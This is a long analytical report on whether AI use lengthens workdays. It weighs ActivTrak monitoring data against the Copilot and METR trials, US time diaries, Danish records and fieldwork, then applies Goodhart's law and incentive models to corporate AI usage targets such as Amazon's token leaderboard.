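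Self-selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose AI lets every user go home half an hour earlier. Their average falls to about 8.4 hours, still half an hour longer than the non-users'. An analyst who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that AI was lengthening the workday.

The example also shows roughly how much self-selection would be needed to explain ActivTrak's figures. With these working hours, the difference would be 48 minutes if about 74 of the consultants and 26 of the payroll staff used AI, and 90 minutes if about 94 and 6 did. Self-selection by job could therefore easily produce the lower figure, but it would have to be extreme to produce the higher one, unless the jobs' hours differed by more than they do here. Real workforces vary in other ways, such as seniority, location and part-time work, and these differences can add up.

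### The argument against usage targets, step by step

ActivTrak's result has become part of an argument against AI usage targets. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. AI users have longer workdays than non-users.
2. AI causes at least part of the difference.
3. Their results don't improve enough to match the longer hours.
4. An employer who sets an AI usage target therefore risks overwork without any gain.

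The October study supports the claim that AI users have longer recorded workdays, but it doesn't show that AI is responsible. ActivTrak's best evidence for a causal effect is still its March before-and-after analysis, for which it reported no comparison group.

ActivTrak's data can't show whether AI users' results kept up with their longer hours. Their workdays were 11% to 20% longer, so they would have to achieve 11% to 20% more to match non-users' results per hour of workday. The required increase is much smaller if the extra time includes long breaks. To match non-users' results per hour of productive time in July, AI users would have needed to achieve only about 4.5% more.

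Even if AI did lengthen workdays without improving results, the conclusion would follow only if people who use AI to meet a target behave like people who already use it, and they may not. An employee required to use AI weekly can ask a chatbot one question on Monday morning and lose only a minute. An employee whose manager ranks staff by token use might spend an hour on pointless tasks and then stay late to do the real work. The October comparison cannot show which response is more common.

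A longer average workday also doesn't by itself show overwork. In the March report, ActivTrak found that AI users had 9% more days of "healthy utilization" than non-users, meaning days when their productive hours were close to the employer's goal. AI users' average hours could be higher partly because they had fewer very short days, which an employer might welcome and which wouldn't necessarily harm the staff.

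Mauch's advice that AI usage can't be the whole goal would still be good if AI shortened the workday. Farris made the case in August without relying on longer hours. She warned that rewarding consumption can lead to runaway costs, and that employees may speed up their own tasks without improving the wider process. For example, a salesperson who uses AI to send twice as many quotes doesn't help much if the approvals team can't process them. The October study adds longer hours as another possible drawback of usage targets.

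### What ActivTrak could publish to settle the question

The competing explanations predict different changes when someone starts using AI:

| Explanation | That person's workday | Completed work |
|---|---|---|
| People with long days adopt AI | no change due to AI | could rise or stay the same |
| AI draws people into more work | longer | rises |
| Checking poor AI output takes extra time | longer | stays the same or falls |

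The most useful thing ActivTrak could publish is the length of people's workdays before and after they adopt AI, alongside those of similar colleagues who don't. It already has much of this data. It published changes in categories of work from its March before-and-after comparison, but not the change in the length of the whole workday. In July it had records for the same people over three quarters, so it could look at those who moved from no AI use to regular use.

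For example, suppose adopters' workdays rose from 8.6 to 8.8 hours while similar non-adopters' rose from 7.6 to 7.7. Adopters would now work 66 minutes longer than non-adopters, but they already worked 60 minutes longer before they used AI. The best estimate of AI's effect would be the six minutes by which the gap grew.

This method still wouldn't rule out the possibility that people adopted AI because they had become busier. ActivTrak could reduce this problem by studying employers that gave a whole department an AI tool on the same date, so that the timing depended on the company's rollout and not on each person's workload. It would need to compare everyone who received access, including people who ignored the tool, with similar departments that hadn't yet received it. Including only those who used the tool would reintroduce self-selection.

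Some simpler figures from ActivTrak would also help, such as separate workday spans for light, regular and heavy users, and a comparison of people with the same job, employer and working arrangement. If the difference nearly disappeared among, say, office-based accountants at the same firm, the mix of jobs and locations would probably explain it. That explanation would be much less plausible if the difference remained at an hour or more.

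ActivTrak would need its client companies' records of results to tell useful extra work from time spent correcting AI. A support department, for example, could supply the number of cases its staff resolved and the number that customers reopened. More resolved cases with no rise in reopened ones would suggest that the longer days were producing useful work.

To test usage targets themselves, ActivTrak would also have to know which employers had them. Its March report included a survey of 164 customer companies, in which half of respondents said they did not measure AI's impact on their workforce. In a similar survey, ActivTrak could ask whether and when each company introduced a usage target. It could then compare AI use and workday length before and after that date, using employers without a target as a comparison group.

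## Experiments, labour statistics and fieldwork on AI and working hours

A lottery for AI licences can separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. If a company has 100 licences for 200 interested employees and draws names, the winners should on average have the same jobs, workloads and ambitions as the losers. Any later difference in hours between the two groups comes from the licences or from chance. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms ran such lotteries for Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

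### Microsoft's lottery for Copilot

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers, half of whom were chosen by lottery to receive Copilot, which can summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or transcribe a meeting. Their firms did not require them to use it for particular tasks. The researchers used Microsoft's logs to measure the time each worker spent on email, meetings and documents, then compared changes among workers who received Copilot with changes among colleagues at the same firm who did not. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the lottery prevented them from choosing comparison groups that would favour the product.

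| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | 1.29 less | 3.56 less |
| Email outside regular hours | 2.19 | 0.30 less | 0.83 less |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | 1.44 more | 3.96 more |
| Video meetings | 5.22 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Word (regular Word users only) | 1.63 | no clear change | no clear change |

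The effect of a licence, 1.29 hours, is the difference between winners and losers, including winners who barely used Copilot. The average winner used it in 41% of weeks. To estimate the effect of regular use, the researchers attributed the whole difference to people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had won a licence. This gave 3.56 hours, which implies that these people were about 36% of the winners (1.29 divided by 3.56). If people who used Copilot less often also saved some time, 3.56 hours is too high.

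The average winner spent 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside regular hours. ActivTrak's heavy AI users did 18 more minutes of after-hours work a day than non-users, although that figure covers all kinds of work, not just email.

The two sources conflict more directly on total time spent on email. In ActivTrak's March report, it doubled after people adopted AI, but in the lottery it fell by 11%. Unlike ActivTrak's analysis, the lottery had a comparison group, so much of ActivTrak's increase probably came from something other than AI.

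Copilot did have an advantage, because Microsoft designed it partly to deal with email. The winners may also have benefited because few people had it. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and if everyone could draft emails in seconds, everyone might receive more of them. Dillon and colleagues found no sign of this when they split the sample by how many colleagues had licences, but even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had one.

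Workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, but meetings did not get shorter. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that if AI summaries make meetings more effective, people may be as likely to move more work into them, such as brainstorming, as to cut them back. That would fit the finding that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many.

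The trial's main weakness here is that it did not measure total working hours. Email, meetings and Word took up about 18.5 hours a week before the trial began, less than half of a 40-hour week. Someone who saved an hour on email might have gone home early or spent the hour on a spreadsheet. The winners replied to about as many email threads as before and finished about as many documents, which is some evidence against the idea that AI quickly leads people to take on extra work. But they used an early version of the tool, and mostly on their own.

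### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Allowing for chance, the slowdown could have been between 2% and 39%.

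That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents that write and run code themselves. By February, METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with a 9% slowdown.

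METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they indicate. The developers chose their tasks before a random draw decided which ones they could use AI for, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

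Holding back one task like that can hide nearly all of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and AI cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Other developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. Time also became harder to measure, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running. In May, respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of three times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that figure.

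Neither trial measured the length of the workday. A developer with eight hours of tasks would have needed about nine and a half hours by the early 2025 estimate, and about six and a half by the later estimate for the same developers. But this assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a developer who finishes early may start another one.

### American time diaries

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer takes each person through the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The survey includes work that software on an office computer would miss, such as a site visit or evening paperwork at home. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023. They excluded the technology sector because they wanted to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it.

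The diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues used each occupation's exposure to it, meaning how closely the occupation's tasks match what AI can do. An accountant who never opens ChatGPT therefore has the same measured exposure as one who uses it all day. This deals with the problem that hard-working accountants may be keener on AI, because choosing to use it does not change their measured exposure. However, the researchers cannot tell whether the people who worked longer were the ones using AI.

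The researchers treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment and compared 2023 with 2022. Weekly hours in an occupation three quarters of the way up a ranking by exposure rose by 3.75 relative to one a quarter of the way up, or 45 minutes a day over a five-day week. Leisure fell by about the same amount. The increase appeared only in occupations whose members had averaged under 45 hours a week.

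An average difference of 3.75 hours a week is too large to be a direct effect of using AI. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024, well after the diaries end. If the share in 2023 was 40% in the more exposed occupation and 10% in the less exposed one, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 hours a week longer to produce that difference. AI might also have lengthened non-users' days if employers began to expect more from all their staff, but this would have had to happen within about a year.

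Other changes in 2023 may have affected working hours in exposed jobs. Many are office jobs, and a shift from home working back to the office, for instance, could have altered hours. Jiang and colleagues allowed for changes in each state and industry, but this would not account for a change that affected an insurer's analysts but not its cleaners.

Over the full 20 years, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. For this analysis, the researchers used a language model to compare job descriptions with AI patents, which range from a 2002 patent for auto-completion to recent ones for text generators. Management analysts rank near the top for exposure and barbers near the bottom, but the two would probably work different hours even without AI. When the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time, the figure fell to 1.15 hours a week, or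 about 14 minutes per working day. This estimate is more believable, but it covers two decades of AI in a broad sense and is only weak evidence about chatbots.

Jiang and colleagues argue that people worked longer because AI made each hour of their work more valuable. Hours and hourly pay both rose more where people were more exposed to AI that complements their work. They found little link between exposure and the number of jobs, so the longer hours probably did not come from staff covering for laid-off colleagues.

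They also point to monitoring. After the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in remote-capable occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring technology. This is awkward for companies that sell such technology, including ActivTrak, but it cannot explain the gap ActivTrak found between AI users and non-users, since its software monitored both groups. The increase in hours was also larger where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers had less power to refuse longer hours.

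### Danish records of hours and pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identify which workers used AI. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountancy, software development, law and teaching. They then linked each person's answers to official monthly records of hours and pay that begin long before ChatGPT's release.

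The pay records contain a good example of self-selection. In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. The same people already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so looking only at 2024 could make AI seem responsible for the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how users' and non-users' records changed after November 2022, allowing for any earlier trends. They found no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, which is less than ten minutes of an eight-hour day. Press accounts may still quote 1%, the limit in an earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The result was the same for daily users and for people who said AI saved them a lot of time.

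The study also has the best evidence so far on employers that promote AI. About 43% of the workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use. Among workers whose employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41% had tried a chatbot and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, the shares were 76% and 18%. Yet total hours at encouraging workplaces did not change relative to other workplaces, again to within 2%. This shows that an employer can get many more people to use AI without any visible change in recorded hours. An AI usage target with a ranking or bonus attached could have a different effect, because it puts more pressure on people than encouragement does.

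Users estimated that they saved about 3% of their working hours. But 85% of those who saved time spent at least some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), by contrast, professionals who used AI reported working 2.8% less because of it, a reduction too large to be consistent with the Danish records.

AI also created work. Even without any employer initiative, 12% of Danish users said chatbots had given them more to do, either more of the same tasks or new ones. Much of the new work was checking AI's output or fitting the tools into existing routines. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. Comparing users with non-users misses this kind of effect because AI has added work for both groups.

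The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on recorded hours. The tax authorities compile the records, which may omit unpaid work such as answering email at ten in the evening. A salaried lawyer could work 50 hours a week and be recorded as working her contracted hours. The records also end in December 2024, when only about 16% of the surveyed workers used a chatbot every day and few people had agents that could work unattended.

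### Why the American and Danish results differ

The American diaries include unpaid evening work that the Danish records may omit. If AI mainly adds unpaid work, Jiang and colleagues' finding of longer hours and Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of no increase could both be correct.

Workers' bargaining power may also matter. Jiang and colleagues found the largest increases where workers had little of it. In the Danish study's occupations, about 90% of people worked in the public sector or for larger private firms, where collective agreements are common. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on pay among software developers, who mostly negotiate individually, though the study's estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

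One Danish comparison is close to the American method. Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether the 11 exposed occupations, users and non-users together, had diverged from the rest of the economy. Their share of all recorded hours stayed at 20% before and after ChatGPT. If people in those jobs had begun working 10% longer than everyone else, with staff numbers unchanged, that share would have risen to nearly 22%. This makes it less likely that the two studies disagree only because one measures exposure and the other measures use. Either Danish records miss the kind of extra hours found in the American study, or those hours had little to do with chatbots.

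The Danish study is the better guide to AI's effect on paid hours, because it follows the same people over time and records which of them used AI. No equally good study covers unpaid hours. The American survey could help by adding a question about whether people used AI at work on the diary day.

### Eight months at a technology company

An observer in the office can notice work that payroll systems don't record. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas business school, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 staff. She watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor at the school, described their early findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026.

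Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, "often without being asked to do so", as the researchers put it. Ye explained how this built up in an interview with Laura Counts of the business school. People began doing work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. Because prompting takes so little effort, they sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them, and their natural breaks started to disappear. They also kept several jobs going at once, reviewing code or attending a meeting while AI worked in the background.

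People enjoyed much of this, and described momentum and a sense that they could do more when they talked about using AI in the moment. But some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye warned that colleagues and managers can come to see the extra output as normal, which pushes people to do still more. She argued that constant switching and too little rest could impair judgement and lead to mistakes in the long run.

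This is one way AI could lengthen the workday span without adding many hours of work. Someone who stops at half past five and sends one prompt at nine adds three and a half hours to the span but perhaps two minutes of work. Prompts sent during lunch fill a break with work but don't change the span.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a similar spread of work across the day among software developers at another company. After they adopted AI, the share of their activity at unusual hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. The researchers defined unusual hours by each developer's own habits in 2024, which is fairer to early risers than a fixed nine-to-five schedule.

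The paper warns that these figures overstate any increase in hours. It measures the working day by the times at which developers submitted or reviewed code, so doing more of either can make the day look longer. A developer who works from nine to five and submits code at eleven and three appears to have a four-hour day. If AI helps her make five submissions, the first at ten and the last at half past four, her day seems to have grown by two and a half hours. Some of the changes may also be unrelated to individual developers' adoption of AI. Submissions per developer rose by about 36% at adoption, but by only 15% once the researchers allowed for changes across the company in the same month.

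As a remedy, Ye and Ranganathan propose an "AI practice", a set of deliberate limits on the pace of work with AI. Before a big decision, for example, a team might pause to hear one counterargument or to say how the choice serves the company's goals. It might also handle AI's less urgent output in batches, keep some hours free of interruptions, and set aside time for people to talk to one another. These suggestions are sensible but not yet tested. An employer could test them by introducing them in half its teams and comparing evening activity and errors after a few months.

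A study of one company can show that something happens and how, but not how common it is. Technology workers with easy access to AI may be unusually keen to experiment, and they have more freedom to invent new projects than a claims handler whose work arrives in a queue. The study also had no similar company without AI for comparison, so growth or a tight deadline might have caused some of the extra work. Ye relied on what she saw and what people told her, and didn't measure how many hours they gained or lost.

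### Where the evidence on hours agrees and clashes

| Study | What it knows about AI use | How it measures time | Result for working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | who won a licence | logs of email, meetings and Word | less email, including after hours; total unknown |
| METR | which tasks allowed AI | time per task | slower in early 2025, probably faster later; workday unknown |
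| Jiang and colleagues | each occupation's exposure | diaries of the whole day | 1.15 to 3.75 hours a week longer |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | each person's own report | official records | no change above 2% |
| Ye and Ranganathan | observation and interviews | observation and interviews | work spread over more of the day |

None of these studies found that AI users generally went home earlier. Danish workers mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks, and employees at the company Ye studied found new tasks to fill it. The Copilot trial is less clear because nobody knows where the saved time went. AI probably won't shorten the working day unless someone decides that it should.

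The studies differ on whether total working hours rise. Copilot cut the time people spent on email in the evening, while the staff Ye observed used their evenings to start new work. The type of tool may explain the difference. Copilot mostly helped people get through messages they already had to answer, and that work ends when the inbox is empty. A tool that can build a prototype or analyse a new dataset gives people more work they could do, with no obvious stopping point.

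The diaries end in 2023 and the Copilot and Danish data end in 2024, so the studies that deal best with self-selection cover much weaker tools than ActivTrak's subjects used in 2026. In METR's later trial, some developers took up unrelated tasks while an agent worked, much as Ye's subjects did. Agents may therefore have lengthened workdays in a way that earlier chatbots did not.

Even so, AI's effect would have to be much larger than current estimates to explain most of ActivTrak's gap of up to 90 minutes. The Danish upper bound is under ten minutes a day, and the most credible American estimate is about 14. Unpaid work and newer tools could push the true figure higher, but self-selection and the use of workday span probably account for much of the rest of the gap. A new experiment that assigned current agents by lottery could narrow the range if researchers recorded people's whole working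 day, including the evening, and not only their time in particular applications.

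## Why rewarding AI usage can fail, and when it can help

None of the studies of working hours isolated the effect of an AI usage target. But economists and psychologists have studied other targets for half a century, and their work gives reason to expect both the failures that critics describe and some successes.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by managing the money supply. Each targeted the measure of money that had moved most closely with national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that in most countries the worst breakdown was in the measure the central bank had targeted. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that a stable pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means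 of control. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he called Britain's experience after it changed its monetary policy in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. She wrote that a measure loses its value once people have to hit it. Goodhart's original law applies even when nobody cheats. For example, an employer may notice that staff who choose to use AI get more done, and conclude that everyone should use it more. But the link may have existed only because those staff used AI where it suited the work.

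Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both happened when American police forces were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some corrupted the number by recording complaints only after they had solved the crimes. Some also distorted justice by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other burglaries, probably including ones they had not committed.

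AI usage targets can fail in two ways. An employee who gives an AI agent a pointless task inflates the usage count. If she instead uses a chatbot for something she does better by hand, she reports her usage honestly, but her work gets worse.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In a well-known 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was an insurance company that gave outstanding employees a 5% raise and nearly everyone else 4%. Anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. The company hoped for good performance, but its rules mainly rewarded turning up. An employer that hopes for better work but rewards log-ins to an AI tool is doing much the same.

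Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that looks inconsistent can be sensible. An employer might reward staff for trying AI and rely on their professional pride to keep up the quality of their work. Whether this is wise depends on how much quality suffers when people chase the reward.

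### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out mathematically how strong such a reward should be. They use the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the bonus may lead teachers to neglect those.

Suppose an employer can measure one activity perfectly and another not at all. The best reward for an extra hour of the measured activity is then

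r = v₁ − k × v₂

where v₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, v₂ is what an hour of the unmeasured activity is worth, and k is how many hours of the unmeasured activity it displaces.

Suppose an hour of AI use is worth $10 to the employer and an hour of careful checking is worth $30. If each extra hour of AI use displaces 12 minutes of checking, k is 0.2 and the best reward is $4. If it displaces half an hour, the best reward is minus $5, so the employer should discourage AI use. If it instead makes checking easier, so that people do six more minutes of it, k is minus 0.1 and the best reward rises to $13. The model therefore allows for some rewards for measurable activities, but it implies that a positive reward should be smaller when the measure is unreliable and employees dislike risk.

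AI usage is a worse thing to reward than test scores. Test scores measure basic skills, which are worth having even if the teacher neglects everything else. An hour of AI use is worth only what it adds to the work, which for many tasks could be zero or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case in which a fixed salary is best. The employee can move time freely between the two activities, and the work is worthless if she does none of the unmeasured one. On a fixed salary she is willing to work up to a point and doesn't mind how she divides her time, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. But if the employer pays even a small bonus for the measured activity, she will spend all her time on it. This may be why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder might earn it by working less carefully.

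Few real employees would abandon quality for a tiny bonus. The more useful point for AI is that asking people to use it may be enough. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, encouragement alone was associated with much wider chatbot use. An employer who wants people to try AI should have a reason to think encouragement won't work before offering money.

### An analyst with a six-hour target

An AI usage target could lengthen the workday without improving results. In an invented example, an analyst has eight one-hour tasks a day, each yielding one unit of useful work when done by hand. Using AI raises the yield to 1.3 units for three of the tasks and lowers it to 0.6 for the other five.

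There is evidence that AI helps with some tasks and hurts performance on others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster, and another in which consultants were 19% less likely to find the correct solution when they used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities. Newer models can do much that GPT-4 could not, so AI may come to help with tasks it used to do badly.

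If the analyst can choose when to use AI, she uses it for the three tasks it improves and produces 3 × 1.3 + 5 × 1, or 8.9 units. If her employer requires six hours of AI use, she must also use it for three tasks it makes worse. Her output then falls to 3 × 1.3 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 1, or 7.7 units, which is less than the 8.0 she would have produced without AI.

| Hours of AI use | Output in eight hours | Extra time by hand to reach 8.9 |
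|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 54 minutes |
| 3 (her own choice) | 8.9 | none |
| 4 | 8.5 | 24 minutes |
| 6 | 7.7 | 72 minutes |
| 8 | 6.9 | 120 minutes |

If her manager still expects 8.9 units, she has to produce the missing 1.2 units by hand, which takes 72 minutes. Her usage figures look excellent, but her day grows from eight hours to more than nine and her output is the same as before the target. If she only had to match what she produced before AI, she would need 18 extra minutes.

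The example also shows that Goodhart's law can apply without any cheating. Before the target, a manager could see that analysts who used AI for three hours produced 0.9 units more than those who didn't, or an extra 0.3 units per hour of use. At that rate, six hours would give 9.8 units. Actual output is 7.7, because the first three hours went to the tasks AI suited best. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this general pattern in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), in which a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people push it too far.

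Cheating might do less damage here. If the employer counts tokens, the analyst can leave an agent running on a pointless task while she works as she did before. She still produces 8.9 units, and the employer pays a larger AI bill. But she gets no useful practice, and the employer gets a false picture of where AI helps.

### Practice and undervalued tools

The best argument for a target is that it can give the analyst practice that makes her better at using AI, which the figures so far leave out. If practice lifts the weak tasks from 0.6 to 1.1 units, the six-hour target yields 3 × 1.3 + 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 1, or 9.2 units, which is more than she produced when she chose for herself. She might never have discovered this on her own, because each early attempt at a weak task produces 0.4 units less than working without AI.

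There is little evidence that people improve simply by using AI more. METR's paper on its first trial with programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), compared developers by their experience with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Up to 50 hours of experience made no clear difference to how much AI slowed developers down. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, so the skill may take a long time to learn, but one person is too small a sample to confirm that.

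In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), the 46 heaviest users among 109 respondents reported larger productivity benefits than the rest. Practice may have made them better at using AI, but the paper allows that they may also have had more suitable tasks or been enthusiasts who overestimated the benefits.

How people use AI may matter more than how often. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a chatbot or with traditional materials. The chatbot improved average performance, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving people concept maps of the subject narrowed the differences,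 so structure or training might help weak users more than a higher usage target.

Using AI can also make people better at their own jobs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If this is common, measuring only what people produce while using AI will understate the benefit.

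A target could also help people who undervalue AI. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that AI would make all eight tasks worse, perhaps because she tried an early chatbot and gave up. She therefore doesn't use it, and produces 8.0 units. Requiring her to use AI for three hours a day for a week could show her that she can produce 8.9. Correcting her belief takes a much smaller target than building skill does, because she only has to find out what the tool can already do.

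It is harder to show that people actually undervalue AI. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a medical-device company that gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees. Only 14.8% had ever sent it a query before the company made use compulsory. The rest may have underestimated it, put off learning it, or correctly judged that it wouldn't help them much. The paper argues that some gaming may be worth tolerating to get people past the initial effort of learning, but this depends on AI being useful to them once they've learned it.

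### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of targets can also argue that poor early results are normal. When firms adopt a major new technology, their productivity may fall at first and then rise above its old level, in a J-shaped curve. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because time spent on training and reorganisation counts as a cost while the know-how it creates isn't measured. But the disruption can also cause a real loss of productivity.

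*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found both the dip and the recovery in census data on tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower productivity, measured as output relative to all their inputs. Their stocks of half-finished goods also rose, a sign that production ran less smoothly. Over the four years to 2021, early adopters that survived grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker.

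This was industrial AI, such as systems that predict demand or spot defects, and the surveys date from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They can't show how long an office worker's dip would last.

McElheran and colleagues' most worrying result for employers with usage targets is an estimated productivity loss of roughly 44% for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. They used a method designed to separate cause from correlation, and they don't think the loss applies to firms that were ready for AI. Usage targets mainly affect people who would otherwise use AI less, so the results of keen early users may not predict a target's effects well.

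The J-curve is a better argument for patience than for counting usage. McElheran told the MIT Sloan School of Management that AI "requires systemic change", but staff can meet a usage target without anyone changing how the work is organised. McElheran and colleagues also traced about half of the productivity loss at older factories to those factories giving up management practices that had worked well. Since a failed rollout looks just like the bottom of a J, an employer needs to decide in advance how long to wait for productivity to recover.

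### When a temporary target makes sense

A target raises output only if practice makes AI better than working by hand on the extra tasks. If practice raises the analyst's weak tasks from 0.6 to only 0.9 units, the six-hour target yields 8.6 units, below the 8.9 she would produce by choosing for herself.

This is also why the target should end. If the weak tasks never rise above 1.0, the target will keep reducing the employer's output. If all five reach 1.1, she will choose to use AI for everything and produce 9.4 units without a target.

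The learning period must also be short compared with the time she will use the skill. Suppose she spends 20 working days at 7.7 units a day before her skill jumps. She produces 24 fewer units over that period than she would with free choice. She then produces 9.4 units a day, a gain of 0.5, so the employer makes up the loss after another 48 working days, or 80 if only the three tasks she practised improve. The loss would be smaller if she learned gradually. But if she would have picked up the skill by herself within a month or two, or if the next version of the tool makes it unnecessary, the employer may never make up the loss.

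If the employer still expects 8.9 units while she learns, she will work an extra 24 hours over the 20 days to make up for the early drop in output. An employer who believes in the J-curve should therefore lower how much output it expects during the trial, or set aside paid time for practice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this, since an employer can encourage an activity by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it, as well as by rewarding the activity itself.

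The stakes should be low, because a large bonus or a public ranking gives people more reason to skip checking AI's output or to fake their usage, and faked usage teaches them nothing. The target should also differ between jobs. A six-hour target may be worth trying for an analyst whose weak tasks could improve with practice, but it would waste the time of a colleague whose work AI can't help with. An employer who doesn't yet know which jobs would benefit could start with a few people in each and check their results before asking others to take part.

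## Companies that set AI usage targets

Most of the AI usage targets that made the news in 2026 covered thousands of people at once, and some affected pay or promotion. Few were small, temporary trials of the kind that incentive theory supports. The best-known examples come from technology companies, whose engineers can use millions of tokens in an afternoon.

| Employer | What it counted | What depended on it | Latest reported position |
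|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | developers using AI each week; tokens | officially nothing in performance reviews | ranking closed in May 2026, adoption figures still in use in October |
| Meta | AI use and "AI-driven impact"; tokens | performance ratings | AI use dropped from review guidance in September 2026 |
| Accenture | weekly log-ins | promotion to leadership roles | announced in February 2026 for that summer's promotions |
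| Uber | each team's total use of AI tools | place in a ranking | monthly spending cap for each coding tool |
| Microsoft | tokens and other AI use | place in a ranking | budget limits for engineers |

### Amazon's weekly target and its leaderboard

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in early 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. A developer can count toward the weekly target by asking one question, but moving up a leaderboard takes more tokens.

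In May, the Financial Times reported that some Amazon staff were running MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Roytburg (2026) notes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told employees these counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the newspaper they thought managers were watching the counts anyway. At least one had good reason to think so, since Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* describes an employee who deliberately climbed the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. The employee said workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and called maximising the volume "the most fun I've had at work".

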